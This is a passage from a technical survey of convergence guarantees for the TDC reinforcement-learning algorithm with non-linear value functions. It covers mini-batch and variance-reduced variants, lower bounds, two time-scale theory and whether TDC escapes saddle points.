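at a randomly chosen iterate, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are constants. Small steps no longer control the noise, so large batches have to. Both $T$ and $M$ must be of order $1/\varepsilon$, and the total is again of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

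The mini-batch version uses the same amount of data but makes far fewer updates. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants, Wang and colleagues' theorem requires 100 million updates with one transition each, while the mini-batch version requires 10,000 updates with 10,000 transitions each. A computer can process the transitions of a batch in parallel.

Batches also avoid the extra logarithm for data from a single trajectory. The average of $M$ consecutive samples has a squared error of order $1/M$ even though the samples depend on each other, and the dependence only affects the constant in Xu and Liang's bound. For example, with a mixing bound of $0.9^t$, the squared error is at most $80/M$ times the largest squared length of a sample.

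A large batch also makes the tracking error easier to handle. It gives nearly the true gradient, so $\theta$ and the target $\omega(\theta)$ hardly move when the gradient is small. To get a similar result, Wang and colleagues had to show that the noise in single-sample updates cancels.

However, Xu and Liang's theorem has a gap. It assumes that the $\theta$ update changes at a bounded rate in $\omega$, for all $\omega$. The curvature term is quadratic in $\omega$, so practically every non-linear function violates this assumption. The algorithm does not clip $\omega$, but adding clipping, as Wang and colleagues do, should repair the proof. Xu and Liang's paper also applies the mini-batch method to Greedy-GQ, a related algorithm for learning to act.

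### Momentum and variance reduction

Qiu and colleagues use one new transition per update and give both $\theta$ and $\omega$ step sizes proportional to a common factor $\nu$. Their first algorithm replaces the sampled gradient of $L$ with a running average $q$, a technique called momentum:

$$q_{t+1} = (1-c\nu)\,q_t + c\nu\,g_{t+1},$$

where $g_{t+1}$ is the gradient from the newest transition and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 3$ and $\nu = 0.001$, $q$ averages over roughly the last 300 updates. The noise contributes a term of order $\nu$ to the bound on the squared gradient. The starting conditions, which are the height of $J$ above its minimum and the initial errors in $\omega$ and $q$, contribute a term of order $1/(T\nu)$. The best choice is $\nu = 1/\sqrt T$, which gives the familiar rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

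Qiu and colleagues credit momentum with allowing step sizes of the same order for $\theta$ and $\omega$, but the later theorem by Wang and colleagues allows this for TDC without momentum. The momentum result still has two advantages. It bounds the tracking error as well as the gradient, and it has a version with step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, so the user need not fix $T$ in advance. The shrinking step sizes add a logarithmic factor to the bound.

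The second algorithm evaluates every new transition twice, at the new parameters and at the previous ones. Call the two results $g_{t+1}$ and $\bar g_t$. The update is

$$q_{t+1} = g_{t+1} + (1-c\nu^2)\,(q_t - \bar g_t).$$

Suppose the true gradient has just changed from 2.00 to 1.98, and the new transition gives estimates of 2.50 and 2.48, both too high by 0.5. The errors cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other, so the difference, −0.02, is exactly the change in the gradient. The running estimate $q$ can therefore follow the gradient while adding very little new noise.

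The noise term falls from order $\nu$ to order $\nu^2$. Setting $\nu = T^{-1/3}$ balances $\nu^2$ against $1/(T\nu)$ and gives a rate of $T^{-2/3}$, so the sample complexity is $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants, the algorithm needs a million samples, each with two gradient evaluations, instead of 100 million samples.

### The condition behind the faster rate

The cancellation works only if a transition's error is nearly the same at two nearby parameter vectors. The usual way to state this is mean-squared smoothness. For any two parameter vectors $x$ and $y$ and a random sample $\xi$,

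$$\mathbb{E}\|g(x;\xi) - g(y;\xi)\|^2 \le \bar L^2\,\|x-y\|^2.$$

Ordinary smoothness is weaker than mean-squared smoothness because it limits only how fast the average gradient changes. For example, let $\xi$ be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the sampled gradient at $x$ be 1 if $x > \xi$ and 0 otherwise. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the average gradient is $x$, so ordinary smoothness holds. But at two points a distance $d$ apart, the gradients sampled with the same $\xi$ differ by 1 with probability $d$, so their mean squared difference is $d$. Mean-squared smoothness requires this difference to be at most a fixed constant times $d^2$, which fails when $d$ is small enough.

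The sampled gradient of the MSPBE has no such jumps under the conditions of Wang and colleagues. It consists of products of $\phi$, $\phi'$, $\delta$, $\rho$, $\omega$ and the Hessian. If $\omega$ stays in a ball, each factor is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, so each sampled gradient does too. Variance reduction therefore needs no further assumption about the value function. (Qiu and colleagues say that they do not need bounded $\omega$. For non-linear functions they do, because of the same quadratic term as in Xu and Liang's proof. Their theorem lets the user restrict $\omega$ to a ball, which solves the problem.)

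The theorem is about general min-max problems, so bounded importance ratios would change the constants but not the rate. Data from a single trajectory would need a new proof because the theorem covers only independent samples.

A better rate also may not reduce the guaranteed number of samples at realistic accuracies. The theorem limits the ratio of the step size for $\theta$ to the step size for $\omega$ to $\lambda_v^2/(9L_f^2)$, where $L_f$ bounds how fast the sampled gradients change. For the worked example in the previous section, if the Hessian changes at a rate of at most 1, the worst-case formulas give an $L_f$ of roughly 8,000. This limits the ratio to about $2\times10^{-11}$, some 300 times smaller than the already impractical limit for TDC.

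### Reusing a fixed data set

Wai and colleagues start from $m$ stored transitions and minimise the MSPBE that results from averaging over just those transitions. Their algorithm remembers a past gradient for every transition, along with the average of these stored gradients. To make an update, it picks a transition at random and computes

$$\text{stored average} + \text{new gradient} - \text{stored gradient of that transition}.$$

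For example, suppose two transitions currently have gradients 5 and −3, so the true average is 1. Picking one at random gives an estimate that is off by 4. If the stored gradients are 4.9 and −3.1, with an average of 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for either transition. As the parameters settle, stored and new gradients become similar and the noise disappears, so the step sizes can stay constant.

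The algorithm reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ after order $m/\varepsilon$ gradient evaluations. (Here $\varepsilon$ must refer to the squared norm, since otherwise the bound would beat a known limit for algorithms with exact gradients.) An algorithm that computes the exact gradient from all $m$ transitions needs about $1/\varepsilon$ updates of $m$ evaluations each, which gives a total of the same order. The method therefore needs less computation per update, but this bound does not show a smaller total.

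Wai and colleagues tested it on 5,000 transitions from MountainCar, a task in which a simulated car has to climb a hill. For a data set of that size, $m/\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^{-2}$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0002. The algorithm can also need a lot of memory, because it stores a copy of both $\theta$ and $\omega$ for every transition. With the 63,303 parameters of the 2009 Go experiment, it would have to store about 633 million numbers for 5,000 transitions.

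The bound also concerns the MSPBE of the data set rather than that of the underlying process. A parameter vector can be stationary for the first but not the second, and more passes through the same data do not remove that difference.

### Lower bounds

Arjevani and colleagues prove that the best possible order for general functions is $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ with mean-squared smoothness and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ when only the average gradient is smooth. *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity* (2026) still lists these as the standard rates, written as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ because its $\varepsilon$ bounds the gradient norm rather than the squared norm.

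The proof constructs a function whose coordinates an algorithm must find one after another. The gradient cannot be small until the algorithm has found about $1/\varepsilon$ of them, and the exact gradient at any point reveals at most the next one. A noisy gradient reveals that coordinate only with probability of order $\varepsilon$, so finding each one takes about $1/\varepsilon$ samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm must find about 100 coordinates at about 100 samples each, or 10,000 samples in total. For mean-squared smooth functions, it must find only about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ coordinates, here 10, still at about 100 samples each, or 1,000 in total.

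The chain needs more coordinates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the lower bounds do not apply to a network of fixed size once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If the objective is also smooth enough that its Hessian changes at a bounded rate, a version of SGD with random perturbations and restarts needs only order $\varepsilon^{-7/4}$ samples, even without mean-squared smoothness.

A better analysis probably could not show that plain TDC achieves $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ in general. Arjevani and colleagues cite a result by Drori and Shamir that SGD cannot beat $\varepsilon^{-2}$, even on convex functions. TDC resembles SGD with an additional source of error, so matching the faster rate most likely requires changing the algorithm.

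### What non-linearity costs

With linear features, and under the usual invertibility conditions, $J$ is a quadratic bowl with a single minimum $\theta^*$, where $J = 0$. Xu and Liang prove for mini-batch TDC with constant step sizes that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_T - \theta^*\|^2 \le (1-q')^T\Delta_0 + \frac{A_1}{M},$$

where $q'$ is a positive constant that depends on the step sizes and the features, $\Delta_0$ is the initial error in both weight vectors and $A_1$ is a constant. The starting error now shrinks by a fixed factor per update, so order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates are enough. With batches of order $1/\varepsilon$, the total is $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

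For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants, that is about 90,000 samples, compared with 100 million in the non-linear case. The guarantee is also stronger because it applies to the last iterate instead of a random one, and because it bounds the distance to the solution. When the objective is quadratic, the gradient along each principal axis is proportional to the distance along that axis, so the squared gradient falls at the same rate as the squared distance.

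Bounds for linear TDC took several years to reach this rate. According to Xu and Liang, the first bound for independent samples, in 2018, was of order $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$. Dalal and colleagues improved it to $\varepsilon^{-1}$ the following year and gave a matching lower bound. For data from one trajectory, the bound improved from $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ with logarithmic factors in 2019 to $\varepsilon^{-1}$ in 2020.

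The bowl shape allows a stronger guarantee because it makes the squared gradient at least a constant times the remaining error $J$, so each update removes at least a fixed fraction of $J$. Without this bound, the proof can use only the fact that the total decrease in $J$ is limited. On the spiral, for instance, the squared gradient is $4\eta^2J^2$. Halving $J$ divides the progress of the next update by four, so the fraction of $J$ that each update removes keeps shrinking.

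The gap is even wider for a fixed data set. *Stochastic Variance Reduction Methods for Policy Evaluation* (2017) uses the same min-max form with linear features, where $L$ is convex in $\theta$ as well as concave in $\omega$. The number of gradient evaluations then grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles that number but makes $m/\varepsilon$ 100 times as large.

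### Two time-scale theory with a unique solution

Some general theorems about two time-scale methods allow non-linear updates and still give fast rates. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence*, credit Doan (2022) with a baseline rate of $k^{-2/3}$ for the squared distance to the solution after $k$ updates. Chandak improved this to $1/k$ when both step sizes are of order $1/k$, and to $k^{-a}$ for any $a$ below 1 when the ratio of the step sizes goes to zero. After a million updates, ignoring constants, $k^{-2/3}$ is 0.0001 and $1/k$ is 0.000001.

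In the proof, Chandak subtracts a running average of the noise from the slow variable and analyzes the remainder, which is much less noisy than the slow variable. The running average is small enough to add back at the end. The averaging is only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change.

Sarkar and Aggarwal, who showed that some kinds of tracking error can slow convergence to $k^{-a}$, also propose a correction. A third running average estimates the bias that the tracking error causes, and the algorithm subtracts this estimate from the slow update. In their simplified model, this restores the $1/k$ rate in every case. The correction requires observing the bias term, which TDC cannot do directly because $\omega(\theta)$ is unknown.

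All these results assume that the average slow update pulls towards one solution from everywhere. A common form of the assumption is strong monotonicity. For gradient descent on $J$, it requires a constant $\mu > 0$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta) \ge \mu\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

Chandak's version of the condition, stated in terms of contractions, also implies a unique solution. Linear TDC, which Chandak lists as an example, satisfies such a condition after a suitable change of variables.

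The non-linear MSPBE does not satisfy strong monotonicity under the conditions of Wang and colleagues. Strong monotonicity requires the norm of the gradient of $J$ to be at least $2\mu\|\theta-\theta^*\|$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from the solution. But their conditions bound this gradient everywhere, so no value function can satisfy both sets of assumptions over the whole parameter space.

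Restricting $\theta$ to a bounded region removes this contradiction, but with a network, the region may contain several equivalent minima. Swapping two hidden units with different weights changes $\theta$ but not the estimates or $J$, so a region that contains both a minimum and its swapped version has no unique solution. Strong monotonicity can still hold close to a single minimum where $J$ curves upwards in every direction. The $1/k$ rates could then describe the last phase of a run, provided that $\theta$ reaches such a neighbourhood and stays there.

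Using constant step sizes and data from a single trajectory does not remove the need for these assumptions. *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) proves that the squared error settles at order $\beta + \alpha^2/\beta^2$ or less, in the notation used here. It too assumes a strongly attracting solution, and it assumes that both variables stay in bounded sets.

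Chen and colleagues obtain even faster convergence, up to exponential, if the noise vanishes near the solution. This result would rarely apply to TDC, because its updates usually keep fluctuating even at a TD fixed point.

### Plain TD with a non-linear function

A few papers prove convergence for ordinary TD, without a second weight vector, despite the spiral example. One approach relies on very wide networks, which are nearly linear close to their initial weights. Xu and Liang mention that Cai, Yang, Lee and Wang used this property in 2019 to prove a convergence rate for TD.

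A network with $n$ hidden units shows why this happens. Let

$$V_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n b_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x_s),$$

where each $b_j$ is fixed at 1 or −1 and TD learns only the weights $w_j$. The gradient in $w_j$ is $b_j\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_s)\,x_s/\sqrt n$. Suppose $x_s$ has length 1, the slope $\sigma'$ changes at a rate of at most 1, and the weights together move a distance $R$ from their starting point. Adding up the squared changes over all units shows that $\phi_\theta(s)$ changes by at most $R/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 units and $R = 1$, that is 0.01, although the estimates themselves can change by an amount of order 1.

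The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function whose features are the gradients at initialisation, and on-policy TD converges for linear functions. This is consistent with TD's divergence on the spiral, which happens because TD follows a tangent line that keeps turning, while the tangent plane of a very wide network hardly turns. When there are more parameters than states, many parameter vectors can solve the linear problem, but they all give the same estimates.

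This argument has the same limits as the linear theory. Linear TD can diverge with off-policy data, and so can TD with a wide network. The argument also depends on the network's random initial features staying almost fixed, so the solution is only as good as those features. When networks outperform linear functions, it is usually because they learn better features.

Sridhar and Johansen (2025), in *TD(0) Learning converges for Polynomial mixing and non-linear functions*, make a much broader claim. Their theorem states that for a general non-linear function, with high probability,

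$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\| \le C\,t^{-c/2} + C'\alpha_t^{\,p},$$

where $c$ describes how fast the data mix and $p$ how smoothly the average update depends on $\theta$. The theorem assumes bounded updates and a point $\theta^*$ where the average update is zero. It does not assume that this point is unique or that it attracts the updates.

A counterexample to the theorem has a single state that always returns to itself with reward 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V_\theta = \cos\theta$. The TD error is $-0.1\cos\theta$ and the slope of $V_\theta$ is $-\sin\theta$, so each update adds $0.05\,\alpha\sin2\theta$ to $\theta$. The update is zero at every multiple of $\pi/2$. Starting from $\theta = 0.1$, TD increases $\theta$ towards $\pi/2$, where the value estimate is correctly 0. But $\theta^* = 0$ also meets the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem would imply that $\theta$ converges to both 0 and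 $\pi/2$.

One part of the proof also assumes that the average update never points away from $\theta^*$. This excludes $\theta^* = 0$ in the example, but it does not guarantee convergence, because an update that is zero everywhere also satisfies it. The proof ends with a constant that does not shrink with $t$. To remove it, Sridhar and Johansen suggest step sizes for which the sum of all squared step sizes so far is at most a constant times a power of the current step size. No schedule that shrinks to zero can achieve this, because the sum never decreases while the current step size goes to zero.

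Their concern about mixing is still useful, because systems with bottlenecks may approach their stationary distribution only like $t^{-c}$ instead of exponentially. The proof by Wang and colleagues can be adapted to this case, but the bound becomes weaker. If $c = 2$, getting within $\beta$ of the stationary distribution takes about $1/\sqrt\beta$ steps instead of $\log(1/\beta)$. The noise term $\beta\tau_\beta$ then becomes $\sqrt\beta$, the best step sizes are of order $T^{-2/3}$, and the bound on the squared gradient falls only like $T^{-1/3}$.

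## Does the algorithm reach minima or saddle points?

Nobody appears to have proved that TDC avoids saddle points. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that the points TDC approaches could be "second-order stationary or potentially saddle points". Related theory suggests that TDC would normally leave a saddle point. A theorem from 2026 should rule out convergence to one, but only for a slightly modified algorithm with shrinking step sizes.

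A first-order stationary point is any $\theta$ where $\nabla J$ is zero, and Theorem 1 concerns nothing more than that. At a second-order stationary point the Hessian $\nabla^2J$ also has no negative eigenvalue, so $J$ does not curve downwards in any direction. If the Hessian does have a negative eigenvalue, the point is a strict saddle. (This definition includes local maxima with downward curvature, which an algorithm should leave as well.)

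*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with the function $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac14y^4 - \tfrac12y^2$. It has minima at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and a saddle point at the origin, which is a minimum along the $x$ direction and a local maximum along the $y$ direction. Near the saddle point, each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\alpha$ and $y$ by about $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, gradient descent started near the origin at $y = 0.000001$ reaches $y = 0.1$ after about 121 steps and then converges to the minimum at $(0, 1)$. Among starting points near the saddle point, only those with exactly $y = 0$ converge to it.

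### The stationary points of J

The gradient formula for $J$ has a simple factorisation. Since $\omega(\theta) = A_\theta^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$, the TD term $\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$ equals $A_\theta\,\omega(\theta)$. Every term of the formula then ends in $\omega(\theta)$, so

$$-\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta) = M(\theta)\,\omega(\theta),$$

$$M(\theta) = A_\theta - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\,\phi'\phi^\top] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega(\theta))\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\big].$$

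The gradient can therefore vanish in two ways. If $\omega(\theta) = 0$, then $\theta$ is a TD fixed point and a global minimum, because $J = 0$ there. Otherwise $M(\theta)$ is singular and maps the non-zero vector $\omega(\theta)$ to zero, and $J = \omega(\theta)^\top A_\theta\,\omega(\theta)$ is positive.

All strict saddles have $J > 0$, but so do poor local minima, and so does the global minimum if the problem has no TD fixed point. A guarantee of second-order stationarity would exclude the strict saddles but not these minima.

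For linear functions the second derivatives are zero, and $M(\theta)$ is the constant matrix $A - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\phi'\phi^\top]$. (Na and Lee use $M$ for minus the transpose of this matrix.) If $M$ is non-singular, $M\omega = 0$ implies $\omega = 0$, so the only stationary point is the TD fixed point. $J$ has no saddles even if $M$ is singular, because it is a convex quadratic. In the singular case, however, its minima can lie above zero, as in Na and Lee's three-state example.

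The factorisation also shows when a small gradient implies a small $J$. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of $M(\theta)$, so that $M(\theta)$ never shrinks a vector by more than the factor $\sigma$. Then

$$J(\theta) \le \frac{C_\phi^2}{4\sigma^2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

With $C_\phi = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a squared gradient of 0.0001 guarantees that $J$ is at most 0.0025. But for non-linear functions, the conditions of Theorem 1 give no lower limit on $\sigma$.

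Those conditions do not exclude saddles either. Take four equally common states, each of which ends the episode, with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0. Let the estimates be $\cos\theta_1$, $\sin\theta_1$, $\cos\theta_2$ and $\sin\theta_2$. These functions are bounded and smooth, and both eigenvalues of $A_\theta$ are 1/4 everywhere. The formulas give $\omega(\theta) = (-\sin\theta_1, -\sin\theta_2)$ and

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac14\big(\sin^2\theta_1 + \sin^2\theta_2\big).$$

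| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $J$ | Eigenvalues of $\nabla^2J$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | TD fixed point |
| $\pi/2$ | 0 | 1/4 | −1/2, 1/2 | strict saddle |
| $\pi/2$ | $\pi/2$ | 1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | maximum |

In practice, $\omega$ helps to distinguish a TD fixed point from other stationary points, because $J(\theta)$ is the mean square of the predicted TD error $\phi^\top\omega(\theta)$. A user can estimate $J(\theta)$ by holding $\theta$ fixed, letting $\omega$ settle, and averaging the squared prediction over fresh states, although remaining noise in $\omega$ makes the estimate slightly too high on average. An estimate well above zero where the gradient is small suggests a saddle point or a poor minimum, but does not show which.

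### How stochastic gradient descent leaves a saddle

Two separate arguments explain why gradient methods rarely stop at strict saddles. The first relies on a random starting point. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent with exact gradients and a small enough constant step size converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero. In the mountain-pass example, the starting points that lead to the saddle form the line $y = 0$, which has no area. In general, the points near a strict saddle from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume. Each update is invertible if the step size is small, so the set of all starting points that eventually reach this surface also has zero volume.

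The other argument, which goes back to Robin Pemantle's 1990 work, relies on noise. If each update contains some noise along a direction of downward curvature, the noise moves the parameters off the saddle point, and the curvature then amplifies the displacement exponentially.

The four-state example shows both steps. Suppose TDC is at the saddle $(\pi/2, 0)$ and $\omega$ is exact. A sample from the first state moves $\theta_1$ by $-\alpha$, a sample from the second moves it by $+\alpha$, and the other two states leave it alone. Each update also multiplies any existing displacement by about $1 + \alpha/4$. After $k$ updates, the variance of the displacement is about

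$$\alpha\big(e^{\alpha k/2} - 1\big).$$

For $\alpha = 0.0001$, the typical displacement reaches 0.1 after about 92,000 updates. That is less than 0.1% of a run of 100 million updates, the run length $T$ for which $\alpha = 1/\sqrt T$.

In 2015, Rong Ge and colleagues derived finite-time bounds from the noise argument by adding noise in all directions. Chi Jin and colleagues showed in 2017 that occasional small perturbations are enough for gradient descent. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends this to stochastic gradients. It shows that perturbed SGD finds an approximate second-order stationary point with gradient norm at most $\varepsilon$ in order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same order that Ghadimi and Lan need for a small gradient alone. This bound requires sampled gradients that change at a bounded rate. Otherwise,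 it grows by a factor equal to the number of parameters.

Plain SGD can escape saddle points without added noise if its sampling noise has a suitable directional spread. In *Second-Order Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Optimization*, Vlaski and Sayed (2019) require noise along some descent direction at every strict saddle. In *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019) assume what they call dispersive noise and obtain a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance on the gradient norm.

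### Is a saddle of J also unstable for TDC?

TDC updates $\omega$ as well as $\theta$, so a delay in $\omega$ might in principle stabilise a point that gradient descent would leave. A calculation near a stationary point $\theta^*$ shows that this cannot happen if $\alpha/\beta$ is small enough. Let $u = \theta - \theta^*$, and let $z$ be the tracking error. To first order, the average updates are

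$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta u &= \alpha\big(-\tfrac12\nabla^2J\,u + Bz\big),\\
\Delta z &= -\beta A_\theta z - \nabla\omega\,\Delta u,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $B$ is the derivative of the average $\theta$ update in $\omega$, and $\nabla\omega$ is the derivative of the target $\omega(\theta)$.

When $\alpha/\beta$ is close to zero, $z$ dies out quickly and $u$ grows in exactly the directions where $J$ curves downwards. As the ratio rises, a growing direction can disappear only if its growth rate crosses the imaginary axis. The bounds $\|B\| \le L_g$, $\|\nabla\omega\| \le L_\omega$ and $A_\theta \ge \lambda_v$ exclude such a crossing as long as

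$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < \frac{\lambda_v}{L_gL_\omega}.$$

Once its limit on the ratio is corrected, the convergence proof already requires $\alpha/\beta$ to be at most about $\lambda_v/(2L_g^2L_\omega)$, which is the stricter condition whenever $L_g$ exceeds 1/2. Every strict saddle of $J$ is therefore also unstable for the average TDC update at step sizes where the bound holds.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) contains a similar result for general min-max problems, where one variable descends while the other ascends, as in GTD2. Stationary points that are not local solutions become unstable once the ascending variable learns sufficiently faster. In one of its examples, a spurious point attracts the iterates when both variables use the same step size and repels them when the ratio exceeds two. (That objective is not concave in the ascending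 variable, whereas the MSPBE's min-max form is.)

### What the noise and the tracking error do

Instability only amplifies an existing displacement, so something else must create it. TDC's sampling noise usually does, as in the four-state example, but this noise can be zero in the escape direction. Suppose two equally common states each lead directly to the end of the episode, and their values depend on one shared parameter $\theta$. At some $\theta$, let their TD errors be 3 and 1, let both slopes $\phi$ be 1, and let the second derivatives of $V_\theta$ be 1.5 and −0.5. Then $\omega(\theta) = 2$ and $J = 4$. The curvature terms $h$ for the two states are 3 and 1, which cancel the TD terms, so neither sample moves $\theta$. This point can be a maximum of $J$, depending on the third derivatives of $V_\theta$. The samples still push $\omega$ up and down by $\beta$, and once $\omega$ is slightly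 off its target, the $\theta$ updates are no longer zero. The resulting noise in $\theta$ is smaller than ordinary sampling noise by a factor of order $\sqrt\beta$.

Tracking error also biases the $\theta$ update, and this matters most near a saddle, where the true gradient is tiny. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points in Bilevel Optimization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves an escape theorem that tolerates only extremely small errors in the gradient. For 100 parameters, smoothness constants of 1, a target gradient norm of 0.01 and 90% confidence, the theorem allows an error of about $3\times10^{-15}$. The typical tracking error in TDC with $\beta = 0.0001$ is around 0.01, ignoring constants.

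This comparison is too pessimistic for TDC, because the theorem allows for an error that always pushes back towards the saddle, while TDC's tracking error mostly fluctuates around zero. The linear calculation above already includes the part of the error that comes from the movement of $\theta$. Because the curvature term is quadratic in $\omega$, the fluctuations also leave an average bias of order $\beta$. This bias slightly moves the point where the average update is zero, but that point stays unstable if $\beta$ is small. This argument covers only averages near one saddle, though, and a finite-time theorem would have to control all these effects together.

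### Ruling out convergence to a saddle

The closest result for long runs is in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Earlier stochastic proofs generally required noise with a component of at least some fixed size in every direction. That condition fails whenever parameters outnumber data points, because the noise from $m$ possible samples spans at most $m-1$ directions. Qiu, Ma and colleagues instead go back to relying on the randomness of the starting point. They fix the whole sequence of samples in advance, which makes the algorithm deterministic, and show that the set of starting points from which it converges to an unstable point has zero volume.

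A saddle is stationary only on average, so a single sample usually moves the parameters away from it. To handle this, the proof switches to coordinates that depend on the future samples, which removes the samples' accumulated effect on the linear part of the dynamics. In the new coordinates, every update has the same stable and unstable directions. Parameters that remain near the saddle must lie on a thin surface, as in the deterministic case.

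The theorem allows any update whose average has an unstable zero, so it can treat $\theta$ and $\omega$ as one long vector with a constant ratio $\alpha/\beta$. For TDC it would need the following additions:

- The starting values of $\theta$ and $\omega$ come from a distribution with a density, independently of the data.
- The step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, for example $k^{-0.6}$.
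- $V_\theta$ has continuous third derivatives, since the Hessian of $J$ contains them.
- Every single-sample update is invertible.

Clipping violates the last condition because it maps many vectors $\omega$ to the same point on the surface of the ball. A smooth alternative could leave the updates unchanged inside the ball and gradually pull $\omega$ back when it leaves.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues verify their noise conditions for independent samples and for data sets reshuffled before every pass. They do not treat a Markovian trajectory, but an extension looks straightforward. TDC's behaviour policy is fixed, so the trajectory does not depend on the learner's starting point and the proof can treat the trajectory as given. The proof must then show that certain sums of sampling errors, weighted by the step sizes, converge. For a chain with finitely many states whose distribution converges to the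 same limit from any starting state, the Poisson equation again handles the dependence between samples, and the sums converge if the step sizes decrease and their squares have a finite sum.

This argument would show that TDC converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. It would not show that TDC converges at all, or bound the time it spends near a saddle. It also would not apply to the constant step sizes in Theorem 1, where the randomly chosen iterate can be one that TDC produced while moving slowly past a saddle.

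### Finite-time guarantees for other algorithms

Finite-time second-order guarantees exist for min-max problems of the same type as the MSPBE, but for different algorithms. Huang and colleagues run an inner loop that improves the ascending variable, here $\omega$, before each $\theta$ update. When the estimated gradient is small, they add a random perturbation to $\theta$. The inner loop can meet the strict error limit in a manageable number of steps. If each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, reducing it to $3\times10^{-15}$ takes about 320 steps. With exact gradients, the algorithm needs order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the gradient norm below $\varepsilon$ and the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue above $-\sqrt{L_H\varepsilon}$, where $L_H$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. For $L_H = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output may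 still have a downward curvature of up to 0.1.

This result could apply to the MSPBE of a fixed data set, for which exact gradients are available. This would require a non-singular $A_\theta$, a bounded $\omega$ and third derivatives of $V_\theta$ that change at a bounded rate. Huang and colleagues also assume that the region where the objective is below any given level is bounded. The conditions of Theorem 1 put an upper limit on $J$, so $J$ cannot satisfy this assumption over the whole parameter space.

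Their method for sampled data uses large batches and a separate search for downward curvature. Starting from a small random vector $u$, it repeats

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta_s\big(\widehat\nabla J(\theta+u) - \widehat\nabla J(\theta)\big),$$

where $\widehat\nabla J$ is an estimated gradient and $\eta_s$ a step size. The difference of the gradients is approximately $\nabla^2J\,u$, so directions of downward curvature grow fastest and the search finds them without computing a Hessian. The number of samples is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for the gradient norm, which matches Theorem 1 apart from logarithms and constants. But the bound grows with the tenth power of the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature in the inner problem.

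The sampled method also requires the inner problem for each sample to have a unique, well-determined solution. The MSPBE does not meet this requirement when there is more than one parameter, because a single transition constrains $\omega$ only in the direction of its own $\phi$. The penalty $\mu$ in $J_\mu$ solves this by adding curvature in every direction for every sample. With that penalty, independent samples and a smoother $V_\theta$, the theorem should transfer to $J_\mu$. However, it would still describe a batch method with inner loops, so it would not show whether TDC reaches minima or saddle points.

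Later work reduces the computation needed or covers a wider class of problems, but is not much closer to TDC. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) also reaches order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with small perturbations, using only first derivatives. *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) combines an inner loop with variance reduction.

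*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) goes further in one respect, because its method can converge to solutions where the Hessian in the ascending variable is singular. For the MSPBE, that Hessian is $-2A_\theta$, so the result seems to address the main weakness of the theory for neural networks. However, the method uses exact gradients and comparisons of function values. The paper also requires the full Hessian in both variables to be non-singular, which makes every solution isolated. Networks with redundant parameters don't meet this requirement, because they have curves of equivalent solutions.

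None of these results settles whether single-sample TDC with constant step sizes reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in finite time.

### Saddles where hidden units coincide

Neural networks have many saddles because of symmetry. Suppose two hidden units start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, and the corresponding entries of $\omega$ are also equal. Every sample then changes both units in the same way, so they stay identical. The best network with two identical units is a stationary point among all networks, but often not a minimum, because separating the units could lower the objective. Sampling noise has no component that would separate them.

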